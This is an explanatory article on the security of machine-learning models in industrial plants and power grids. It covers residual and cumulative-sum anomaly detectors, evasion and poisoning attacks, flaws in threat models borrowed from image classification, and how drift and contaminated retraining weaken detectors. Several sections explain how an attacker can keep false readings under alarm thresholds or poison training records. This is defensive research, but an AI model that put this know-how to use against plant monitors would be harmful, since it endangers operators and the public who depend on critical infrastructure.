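# Security of machine learning in cyber-physical systems and critical infrastructure: how it differs from image classification

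## What learned models do in plants and infrastructure

In a cyber-physical system, computers read sensors and act on a physical process. Examples include power grids, waterworks, refineries, chemical plants and most modern factories. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control the process operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the company's office computers. Many operators have added machine learning models to their OT. These models find patterns in past data and use them to forecast demand, identify failing equipment or flag unusual readings.

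These models can fail by accident or because of an attack. Research on such attacks developed largely around image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. An attacker alters the pixels slightly, keeping the change within a set limit (the perturbation budget), until the label changes. A model in a water works takes in flows, pressures and valve commands. Physical laws relate these inputs to one another, and the model's output may ultimately move a valve. The consequences of a failure depend on what the model is connected to.

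### One reading on its way through a plant

In a water storage tank, a sensor measures the level every second or so and sends the value to a local controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The controller compares the level with a set point, the value the operators want, and works out a command for an actuator, here a pump. The pump runs, the level rises, and the sensor measures the new level. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) and says a cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes. The tank's loop is closed because the result feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings whatever the sensors measure, and in manual mode, people control the equipment entirely. Loops can be nested, with a variable in one loop determining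 the set point of another.

The same reading also goes to a supervisory system, which collects values from many controllers and displays them to operators, who can change set points and control parameters from their screens. Engineers call it a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system when it covers a region, as in a grid or pipeline network, and more often a distributed control system when it covers a single plant. A copy of the reading goes into the historian, an archive of time-stamped values. The tank-level series is one channel in that archive, alongside channels for other sensors and for commands such as "pump on". Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed.

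One measurement serves the controller, the operator's display and the archive. A false value that enters at the sensor reaches all three, while a value altered in the archive reaches only the people and models that use the archive. A false reading can also change the physical process, whereas an image classifier's mistake leaves the image unchanged. When the controller acts on a false level, the pump responds and the true level moves, so later readings describe a process that the false value has already changed.

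### Where the models sit

Engineers often sort plant networks into numbered levels, from field devices at level 0 to corporate systems at level 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in several countries, places predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on exported data. The main uses also differ in who or what acts on the result.

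| Use | Usual place | Output | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Controller or supervisory system | An alarm | An operator investigates |
| Estimation | Supervisory system | A value for something no sensor measures | An operator or controller uses the value |
| Forecasting | Control centre or business network | Expected demand or generation | Planners schedule supply |
| Predictive maintenance | Historian | A risk of failure or a remaining lifetime | A crew inspects or replaces equipment |
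| Operator advice | Supervisory system | A suggested action | An operator accepts or rejects it |
| Control | Controller or supervisory system | A command or set point | An actuator moves |

An anomaly detector is a model trained mostly on normal operation that raises an alarm when new data do not fit. Plants use such models to find faults and, in principle, intruders. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes control centres that already detect grid oscillations using data from phasor measurement units, which are fast, synchronised sensors of voltage and current. Engineers are still exploring the newer use of learned models to flag anomalies in those data automatically.

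Estimation supplies values that sensors do not measure. Operators of a chemical plant may know the concentration in a reactor only when laboratory results come back, and a model can infer it in the meantime from temperature, pressure and flow. Grid operators similarly compute voltages across a whole network from a limited set of measurements. Stewart and colleagues mention proposals to use generative models where those measurements are missing.

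Forecasting and maintenance models work on longer timescales. A load forecasting model learns how past demand, weather and the time of day relate to tomorrow's demand. A maintenance model learns to detect signs of wear. Entergy Louisiana, a US utility, uses smart meter data to predict which distribution transformers are close to failing. Stewart and colleagues cite a reported 536 prevented outages, but this figure is uncertain because prevented outages can't be observed directly. They present the project as closed-loop optimisation because the system also reroutes power, but much of what they describe is predicting failures so that crews can replace transformers.

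When a model only advises, a person makes the decision. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes models that give operators real-time recommendations.

When a model is used for control, that person is absent or at least further from the decision. Researchers have tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, on battery dispatch and network switching. Others train a neural network to approximate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the best generator settings within the grid's limits, because the approximation runs much faster. In a more cautious design, the neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check accepts or rejects it. Detection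 models can also trigger control actions. In wildfire regions, a model that flags a sparking line in dry weather can cause that line to be shut down.

### Which uses are common

Demand forecasting and predictive maintenance are well-established uses of AI in the electricity industry. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. S&P Global reports higher figures, 74% for demand forecasting and 75% for predictive maintenance, but describes these as popular use cases, which may include plans as well as working systems. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists the same two uses.

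Fault detection is common too. In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities. The trade magazine T&D World reported that inspections, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management were the most mature uses of AI, while planning and system design lagged. Every respondent was piloting or deploying what Deloitte calls traditional AI, and 38% were piloting or deploying agentic AI, which is software that takes actions by itself. Because "piloting or deploying" covers everything from a trial on one feeder to routine use across a state, the 100% figure doesn't show how widely utilities use traditional AI. The 38% figure is weak evidence that agents control equipment, since utilities may be using them for planning or paperwork.

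Autonomous control remains rare. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation for safety reasons. Even advisory uses were at an early stage in 2024. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) reports that when six grid operators from Australia, Europe and the United States met that September, most were still exploring machine learning for operations. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why, which is one obstacle to wider use.

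Regulators may provide better counts. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI, with the first filings due within 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control systems.

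All of these figures concern electricity and energy companies, so they do not show how many water works or chemical plants run a learned model. They also do not give a separate figure for intrusion detection based on process data, which much of the security research studies. Umer and Jilani (2022), in *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, found that most detectors for industrial systems examined network traffic and fewer examined the physical process. They named false alarms, unfamiliar attacks and computing demands as obstacles to deployment.

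### How a residual detector works

Umer and Jilani distinguish three types of intrusion detector. A signature-based detector compares events with a list of known attacks, so it produces few false alarms but misses new attacks. A specification-based detector compares the process with a mathematical model that experts derive from the plant's design. A behaviour-based detector learns from operating data, and most machine-learning detectors are of this type.

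In one example, a water tank's vendor documents and controllers both gave an upper limit of 1,100 litres, but the recorded volume never went above 900. A reading of 1,000 litres would therefore meet the specification, but a model trained on the level data would treat it as anomalous. The reading might come from an attack, or from a legitimate operating mode (a distinct normal way of running the process) that was absent from the training data.

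Many behaviour-based detectors work with residuals. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts or reconstructs. To build a detector for the tank, an engineer collects a stretch of normal operation and trains a model to predict the next level from recent levels, flows and pump commands. Training adjusts the model until its errors on that record are small. In operation the model makes a prediction p(t) for each time step t, the sensor delivers the measurement x(t), and the detector subtracts:

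r(t) = x(t) − p(t)

Some detectors use reconstruction instead. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to restore it. It learns to restore normal data well, but usually makes larger errors on data with unfamiliar relationships between channels. The reconstruction errors are the residuals.

The simplest alarm rule puts a threshold on each residual. It reacts quickly to a large jump, but a small persistent discrepancy can stay below the threshold for ever. The cumulative sum, a method from statistical quality control, adds up the evidence over time:

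S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

The sum S(t) starts at zero. At each step the detector adds the size of the residual and subtracts an allowance b, which engineers set a little above the average residual in normal operation. The sum therefore tends to fall during normal operation, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero. When S(t) exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero.

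Suppose, for example, that the tank's residual is normally about 0.3 cm per minute, the allowance is 0.5 cm and the threshold is 5 cm. If a leak makes the level fall 1.5 cm more each minute than the flows can explain, the sum grows by 1 cm a minute and passes the threshold in the sixth minute. A single residual of 4 cm, perhaps from a brief inflow that the meter missed, adds 3.5 cm to the sum, which falls back to zero over the next 18 minutes without an alarm. The sum will rarely build up if a leak leaves the average residual below 0.5 cm.

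A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. At 10 cm instead of 5, the same leak would run for eleven minutes before the alarm. To choose a value, an engineer can run the detector on normal data held out from training and pick the lowest threshold that stays within the false-alarm budget, the rate of false alarms fixed in advance. Measuring how many attacks the detector catches makes sense only after the threshold is set.

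A leak, a failing sensor, a new product recipe and a deliberately falsified reading can all produce the same residual, so the operator has to work out which one caused an alarm.

### Attacks on the model and attacks on the plant

The standard vocabulary comes from a NIST (2025) taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and what the attacker controls.

Evasion means changing a model's input at run time, without altering the model, so that its output is wrong. To evade the tank detector, an attacker would supply readings that keep the cumulative sum under its threshold during a real disturbance. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (the white-box setting) can compute such inputs directly, while one in the black-box setting can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

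Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model is trained or retrained. If the historian contains a disturbance labeled "normal", the next version of the detector may learn to accept it. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned data make the model misbehave only when a particular pattern appears, so the attacker needs some control over both the training data and the later input. NIST also describes model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters instead of its data, for example through a supplier. That route matters because smaller utilities often buy products with a model already inside, as Stewart and colleagues note.

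Theft can target the model or its training data. In model extraction, the attacker learns the model's parameters or architecture, typically by submitting many queries and studying the outputs. Other attacks recover information about the training data, such as whether it included a given record. Neither kind of theft directly changes the physical process, but a stolen copy of the model lets an attacker practice evasion offline, and a plant's archived data can reveal how the process runs.

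All of these are attacks on the learned model. An attack on the plant is different and requires no machine learning on either side. Umer and Jilani list well-known incidents in industrial control systems, including the Maroochy sewage spill in Australia, the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges and the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. None of them was an attack on a learned model. Anomaly detectors are meant to notice such events, but the number of simulated plant attacks a detector catches does not measure how well it copes with someone trying to fool it. In *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, Olowononi, Rawat and Liu focus on this second problem and argue that a model that secures a plant must itself withstand attack.

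False data injection means replacing true sensor readings with false ones. If the false readings only mislead the controller, this is an attack on the plant, and the detector may well catch it. If the attacker also chooses values that keep the residuals small, it is evasion as well. The attacker then has to disturb the process while keeping the record looking normal, and success at one can undermine the other.

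For the other uses in the table, an attack on the model can cause harm without a separate attack on the plant. If an attacker distorts a demand forecast, planners will schedule the wrong amount of supply. Where a learned model issues commands directly, a wrong output becomes a wrong action on the process unless a check or a safety instrumented system stops it.

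## The threat model taken from image classification

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Most research on image classifiers has used nearly the same one, in which the attacker receives a random starting image and can alter its pixels within a perturbation budget, a limit on the size of the change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this threat model in well over fifty papers on defences. Researchers have since applied it to sensor data, sometimes almost unchanged.

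### The standard attack on an image

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and y its correct label. The classifier has parameters θ and a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most while staying within the perturbation budget ε:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

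The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three norms in common use. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed by any amount.

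Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to find a damaging change under the L-infinity norm, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Multiplying by the budget ε then changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For example, if three pixels have gradient entries of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02 and the budget is 0.01, they change by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss rises by about 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 0.0092.

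That rise is tiny, but real images have many more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Changing each of n inputs by ε can shift the output by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In their best-known example, they used a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph of a panda. On handwritten digits, with a much larger budget of 0.25, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images.

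The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, which makes it faster but weaker than attacks that take several. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within the budget, and projected gradient descent does the same from a random starting point. All three remain the common benchmarks for classifiers, according to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025). They are also used outside image classification. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) applies the gradient sign formula unchanged to vibration signals, and *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) applies it to anomaly detectors.

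A residual detector's loss is usually the residual itself, so an attacker who wants to hide a disturbance has to lower the loss, and the sign in the formula must flip. Raising the loss on normal readings causes false alarms. A test that applies the image version unchanged to normal data therefore measures how easily small errors trigger alarms, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure evasion.

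The correct answer y is also less secure than for images. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) points out that models trained on unlabelled data normally treat the next reading as the correct answer. That reading also comes from a sensor, so an attacker may be able to change y as well as x.

### Four assumptions

The image threat model contains four assumptions that are reasonable for pictures but doubtful for plants.

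| Assumption | Why it suits images | What differs in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can change every input | One file holds all the pixels | An intruder may reach only some sensors or controllers |
| A small change is one that a person can't see | A person could check the picture | Software checks the readings, and an operator may watch them too |
| Inputs are independent | A classifier labels one picture at a time | Readings form a series, so small errors can add up |
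| One wrong label is the harm | Researchers can count wrong labels | Harm depends on how long an error lasts and what acts on it |

The fast gradient sign method allows the same attack strength on every input, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes. This does not hinder an attacker altering images. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) observes that an attacker can give any pixel any valid colour and still have a valid picture, and that all pixels are equally easy to change. But altering the wrong field in a program or network packet can break it. Sensor channels also differ in how easily an intruder can reach them, and physical laws link the readings of many of them.

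Plants also have fewer inputs than images. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant used to study attacks, has 51 sensors and actuators, according to *SRLR* (2025). A detector that reads 100 time steps from each has 5,100 inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, about thirty times as many. With the same budget for each input and the same average weight, the attack would shift a linear model's output about a thirtieth as much in the plant. The gap is probably narrower in practice, because models with fewer inputs tend to have larger weights.

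The second assumption is weak even for images. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service in which an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Norms also measure human perception poorly. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change under any of these norms. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and wrote that each domain needs its own metric.

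A plant therefore needs another definition of "small", and there may not be one for a valve that is either open or closed. Rosenberg and colleagues make this point about discrete features in general. But Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a justification that doesn't depend on human vision, arguing that a model shouldn't react to changes finer than the precision of the sensor or the stored data. For a continuous channel, engineers could take that precision from the instrument's specification and use it as the limit.

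Independence matters because a limit on each reading doesn't limit the total. As an illustration, a false offset that grows by at most 0.4 cm per reading can reach 24 cm after 60 readings. *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a check on sensor data for maintenance models, similarly found that tightening its threshold by about 40% cut the reach of a covert, persistent attacker by only about 11%, because the threshold limits the size of each step but not how many the attacker takes. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, also warn that a gradual change over hours can keep every reading within its normal range.

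Some defence papers exclude slow attacks by assumption. *zkSTAR* (2025), which describes a detection system for critical infrastructure, assumes that attackers can't keep control of the equipment for long, so the system's guarantees don't cover gradual attacks that take weeks or months. That assumption may be reasonable for a well-guarded site.

An image attack is usually scored by the share of test images it gets mislabeled, with every image counting equally. Errors in a plant differ greatly in their consequences. *ConfGuard* gives the example of an attacker who flips a maintenance model's output without being detected. The error leads to an inspection if the machine is healthy, but to the loss of the machine if it is near the end of its life. An attacker may also want to make the model useless, for example by causing so many false alarms that operators ignore it. Wang and colleagues found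 that most research on cyber-physical systems covers attacks that produce particular wrong outputs, and they called for more work on attacks that put the model out of service.

### Four attributes of an attacker

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (2019), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues argued that the usual norms do not have the same significance outside images. They proposed describing an attacker by four attributes.

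The first is the level of perturbation. In their account, attackers always face at least an L0 limit, which caps how many inputs they can change, because they control only the channels they have compromised and some fields in network traffic can't change without breaking the message.

The second part of the threat model is the attacker's knowledge. Image researchers ask what the attacker knows about the model and its defences. Zizzo and colleagues add knowledge of the surrounding IT system and of the physical process. An attacker who can't predict how the process will respond can only choose the best values for the next time step, and those may make the attack harder to hide later.

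The third attribute is timing. The standard image test averages the score over many random starting points. An intruder in a plant may be able to wait until the detector is weak, so an average over random moments can understate the risk. Engineers should report the score for the worst period in the record separately.

Finally, an operator watching a screen may notice a change large enough to fool the detector. This protection depends on the process, since events on a power grid can happen too fast for anyone to react. The screen may also show false data. Malikussaid and Sutiyo note that Stuxnet replayed normal data to operators while it damaged the centrifuges.

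Zizzo and colleagues tested this description on recorded data from the first stage of SWaT. Their residual detector combined a recurrent neural network, a model suited to sequences, with a cumulative sum much like the one for the water tank. It flagged all three attacks in the stretch of data they analysed.

They then simulated an attacker who could alter some of the channels the detector read. By optimising those values over the whole episode, the attacker kept the summed residuals for both monitored sensors below their thresholds, so the detector missed one of the attacks it had previously caught. The error jumped as soon as the manipulation stopped.

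The attacker in this experiment had perfect knowledge of the system and the detector, which the researchers describe as very strong capabilities. They call the work preliminary. Knowing how the process evolves was crucial for staying hidden. Because the researchers used recorded data, no operator could step in and the altered values could not affect what the plant did next. The experiment shows that an attacker with full knowledge could hide one recorded attack from one detector, but it does not show how often a real intruder would succeed.

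Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to assume that an attacker knows everything about a model. Wang and colleagues left these white-box attacks out of their survey of work mainly from 2018 to March 2023 because they consider such knowledge extremely rare in a working plant. Carlini and Wagner called the same assumption "conservative and realistic", since an attacker can train a substitute model, find altered inputs that fool it, and use them against the original. Wang and colleagues accept that attacks can transfer in this way. They also define a black-box attacker as one who may have some or all of the training data, so a black-box attacker is not necessarily weak.

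The white-box test is useful to a defender as a worst case for the model, even if no real intruder would know so much. An intruder who builds a substitute detector doesn't necessarily learn how a tank or reactor will respond, although archived data might reveal it. The intruder would also have to compute false values as fast as the plant exchanges data, often without being able to try them on the real detector first. Wang and colleagues expect attacks to fail often in systems that respond quickly, and they describe real evasion incidents as still rare.

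### Counting compromised channels

Suppose a detector reads 50 channels, each scaled from 0 to 1. The table compares two changes to its input, using illustrative numbers.

| Measure | All 50 channels change by 0.01 | One channel changes by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| L0 | 50 | 1 |

An L-infinity budget of 0.01 allows a change of up to 0.01 in each of 50 channels but forbids a larger change in a single channel. An intruder who has compromised only one sensor can make only the second change. A count of compromised channels is therefore often the better budget, because it reflects the access an intruder has to gain and engineers can compare it with the protection on each device.

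Researchers on cyber-physical systems already use such counts. Wang and colleagues record both the size of the change and the share of features or devices that the attacker compromised. In one study the attacker altered 2 of 9 sensor readings, and in another 9 of 41 features of network packets. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) summarises later work by Zizzo and others, which also found that an attacker who controls only some of the variables can manipulate recurrent detectors. The paper warns against taking good detection scores on clean data as evidence of robustness.

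Measuring attacks by the number of compromised devices can also produce a curve instead of a single score. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) did this for a city's network of pedestrian sensors. A model without physical constraints assigned 9.4% of pedestrian-hours to the wrong place when one device was compromised, and 62.8% when twenty were. These percentages don't transfer to an industrial plant, but a similar curve for a water works would help its operator decide how many sensors to harden.

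The number of channels an attacker can change doesn't specify which ones they are, and two flow meters on the main line may matter more than ten temperature sensors in a store room. The pedestrian study addressed this by solving the attack for twenty different sets of devices at each budget. The number also doesn't limit how much each channel can change, so a test may need an upper limit for each one, such as the range the instrument can report.

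### What norm-bounded tests can still do

Norm-bounded tests take little computation. The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient, which standard training software already computes. If engineers limit the perturbation on each channel to its sensor's noise or precision, they can check whether the detector reacts strongly to differences that carry no information. A detector that fails this check has a problem even if nobody attacks it, since ordinary noise may occasionally shift its inputs in the same direction.

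Tests with bounded changes to images also allow comparisons between models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. More realistic threat models are harder to define and to search, which is a reason to keep a simple test that different laboratories can repeat.

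When a model used in a plant fails a norm-bounded test, that doesn't prove that an intruder could succeed. An intruder is limited to the feasible set, meaning the altered inputs that an attacker could produce given access, physical relations and timing. An attacker may be able to make a large change to one channel but not a small change to all of them. Engineers have to check whether a harmful input found by the test is feasible before they treat it as a security flaw.

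Passing the test is also weak evidence of robustness, because the attack used may have failed to find the worst input. Gilmer and colleagues cite work that re-examined 18 proposed defences for image classifiers and found all of them less robust than first reported. The one-step method is especially easy to resist by accident, so a careful test also includes the iterative methods.

A threat model that limits the attacker to two or three sensors would miss a break-in at a central server. In the generic SCADA system that Wang and colleagues describe, all sensor readings pass through such a server. *zkSTAR* assumes that an attacker manipulates data at a single point, which may be a sensor or the IT and SCADA systems, and that the false values then travel on to the detector. An intruder at the server could alter many channels after a single break-in, so it is again plausible to assume that the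 attacker can change every input.

Engineers can allow for this by counting points of access as well as channels. One test could give the attacker control of a single sensor, another control of everything behind one controller, and a third control of every channel that passes through the server. An attacker who controls the server does not need to keep the changes small, so the third test should allow large ones.

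## Changing data: operating modes, drift and contaminated retraining

Tests compare altered readings with a record of normal operation, whatever access the attacker has, and in a plant that record goes out of date. A detector in a water works, for example, is trained on last year's readings but has to classify this year's. Image benchmarks largely avoid this problem because researchers usually draw the training and test pictures from the same collection. Both sets then follow the same distribution, meaning that any kind of picture is about as common in one as in the other.

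### Why normal data change

Drift is gradual change in a process or its sensors that makes old training data less representative. Pumps wear and need more power to move the same flow. Filters clog, catalysts age, and river water gets colder in winter. Other changes are sudden, such as when a technician recalibrates a flow meter and its readings become 2% higher, or when a factory introduces a new product. During start-up and shutdown, a process passes through temperatures and pressures that it never reaches in steady production.

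Seasons and operating modes recur, so a long enough record will contain examples of each, but it can't include wear that hasn't happened yet.

Even short recordings from testbeds contain such changes. *DAICS* (2020), which proposes a detector for industrial control systems, reports that the normal behaviour of some devices differs between the training and test data in both SWaT and WADI, a water distribution testbed from the same research centre. A detector trained on the earlier data then raises more false alarms because it treats normal events as anomalies.

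*CANDI* (2026), a paper on adapting detectors to changing data, tests whether SWaT is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay constant over time. The p-value was 0.83, and researchers normally call data stationary only if it is below 0.05. A high value doesn't prove that the data are changing, but it gives no support for treating them as fixed.

Some researchers have dealt with the problem by leaving the changing devices out of the model. This reduces false alarms, but the detector no longer checks those devices. *DAICS* also argues that adjusting the detector's alarm settings is not enough, because the model of normal behaviour has to change with the plant.

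### Many normal readings, few attacks

Plants constantly produce normal data, but few operators have data from an attack on their own process. Researchers therefore stage attacks on testbeds, but the attack recordings are still short. The WADI dataset covers 127 sensors over 14 days of normal operation and only 2 days with attacks, according to *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026).

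A dataset can contain many attack readings but few distinct attacks. In the version of SWaT used in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, 54,621 of 449,919 readings come from attacks, but these are successive readings from a limited number of staged episodes, so hundreds of them may describe the same attack.

The scarcity of attack data is a large part of why most detectors learn from normal data only. It also means that engineers can't tune a detector's threshold on attacks from their own plant and have to set it from a false-alarm budget. Measured detection rates are uncertain too. If a detector catches ten out of ten staged attacks, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate extends down to about 70%, and even that assumes future attacks will resemble the staged ones.

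About 12% of the readings in SWaT come from attacks, far more than a working plant would expect. A detector that raises four false alarms a day will raise about 1,460 in a year, and there may be no attacks in that year. Operators will therefore judge it mostly by its false alarms, which drift can quickly multiply.

### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose a detector's residuals follow a normal distribution during normal operation, and an engineer scales them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, and raises an alarm when the residual is above 3. This happens with a probability of 0.135% in normal operation, so operators see about 4 false alarms a day.

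Then a sensor drifts and the mean residual rises to 2. The threshold is now only one standard deviation above the mean, so the residual has about a 15.9% probability of exceeding it. The detector raises about 457 false alarms a day, or one every three minutes, even though there is no attack.

The quickest fix is to raise the threshold from 3 to 5, which brings the count back to 4. The table shows the same detector during and after the drift.

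| Situation | Mean residual | Threshold | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sensor has drifted | 2 | 3 | 457 |
| Engineer raises the threshold | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Technician corrects the sensor | 0 | 5 | Fewer than 1 in three years |
| False data add 2 to the residual | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Leaving the threshold at 5 after the technician has corrected the sensor makes false data harder to notice. False data that add a constant two standard deviations to the readings would then cause about 4 alarms a day, which is the number operators are used to. With the original threshold, they would have caused 457 alarms a day.

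A detector that uses the absolute value of the residual, like the one for the water tank, has another weakness while the drift lasts. If the mean is 2 standard deviations and the limits are −5 and 5, false data can push the residual down by seven standard deviations before its average reaches the lower limit. Engineers could avoid this by subtracting the new mean instead of raising the threshold, but that updates the model, so they need to know that the shift came from the sensor and not from an intruder.

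Real residuals only roughly follow a normal distribution, and successive residuals are correlated, so alarms come in clusters. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* reports measured false-alarm rates for street counters, which are not plant equipment but do show strong seasonal changes. In two years of attack-free data, a fixed threshold of three standard deviations raised false alarms in 4.7% of hours on average, with the rate ranging from 2.1% to 8.3%. At five standard deviations, the average was 0.6%. Neither fixed threshold stayed close to the researchers' target of 1%.

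They came closest with a threshold that loosens slightly after each alarm and tightens slightly after each quiet hour. Its false-alarm rate averaged 1.1% and stayed between 0.8% and 1.4%. They also replayed data from the pandemic, when pedestrian counts collapsed. In the first month, the fixed five-deviation threshold raised an alarm in 83% of hours and the adjusting one in 42%. The adjusting threshold stabilized after 19 days, while the fixed one never did.

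The adjusting rule does not distinguish between causes of more frequent alarms, so it would also loosen in response to persistent false data. Gradual attacks were hard for every detector in the study to catch. When the false offset grew over thirty days, even the best detector missed 26% of attacks within the first week.

### Telling the detector which product the plant is making

Operating modes can create a blind spot without any drift. Suppose a flow is normally near 20 units for product A and near 60 for product B (illustrative numbers). A detector trained on both products will accept a reading of 60 while the plant is making A. It may also accept 40, which is normal for neither, if it has learned to interpolate between the two products. A detector trained only on A would reject both readings.

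*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark for three decades. The plant makes two liquid products, G and H. The study covered three operating modes: mode 1 makes equal masses of each, mode 3 makes 90% G, and mode 5 makes 90% H. The detectors read 52 variables every three minutes.

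The researchers trained one autoencoder on normal data from all three modes and compared it with three autoencoders of the same design, each trained on a single mode. They set every threshold at the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on normal data. This allows many false alarms, because about 5% of normal readings exceed such a threshold, or about 24 a day at 480 readings a day.

To measure the blind spot, Islam and Carden changed the simulated plant's product without telling the detector. The single-mode models detected every change. When the plant was supposed to be in mode 1 but was actually in mode 5, the shared model detected the change in only 2 of 9 runs, a miss rate of 77.8%. Their abstract presents this figure as a general result, but in their detailed results it is the shared model's worst case. With only nine runs, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would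 run from about 3% to 60%.

The shared model unsurprisingly accepted readings from mode 5, since its training data included that mode and it had no input indicating that the plant should have been making something else. The experiment is therefore relevant to attacks that move a plant into the wrong recipe, or that make one product's readings look like another's. It does not measure how well either design detects a small false offset within the correct mode.

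Product information improved the detection of ordinary faults by a smaller amount, and neither design detected them well. Across 28 types of simulated fault, the average F1 score rose from 0.464 to 0.532. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies that the detector catches, and a perfect score is 1. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks faults above normal readings, rose from 0.681 to 0.722, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

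The product label also becomes an input that the operator has to protect. A late label will cause alarms during a legitimate changeover, and an intruder who can alter the label could make the detector apply the wrong model. Islam and Carden propose a future system that infers the mode from the sensors. False sensor readings could then affect which model checks them, so a label from the production schedule would be more independent of the sensors.

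Separate models also need separate training data. A new product has none at first. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula, 2025) notes that a detector trained in one of the Tennessee Eastman plant's six modes is not guaranteed to work in another. The operator will eventually have to retrain.

### How bad records enter a retrained model

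Retraining starts with collecting recent data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* lists the usual sources, including historian exports, archived sensor readings, engineering workstations, alarm logs and operators' notes. Anyone who can write to one of these can change what the next model learns without touching the process. False readings from a compromised sensor also end up in the archive.

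Bad records can also get into the training data by accident. An engineer may forget to label an attack or fault, enter the wrong start time for it, or merge two exports carelessly. The effect on the detector is the same as if someone had done it on purpose.

The next step is to select the normal records. Nobody can check millions of readings by hand, so a common rule is to keep those that raised no alarm. The old detector's alarms therefore determine which data the new detector is trained on.

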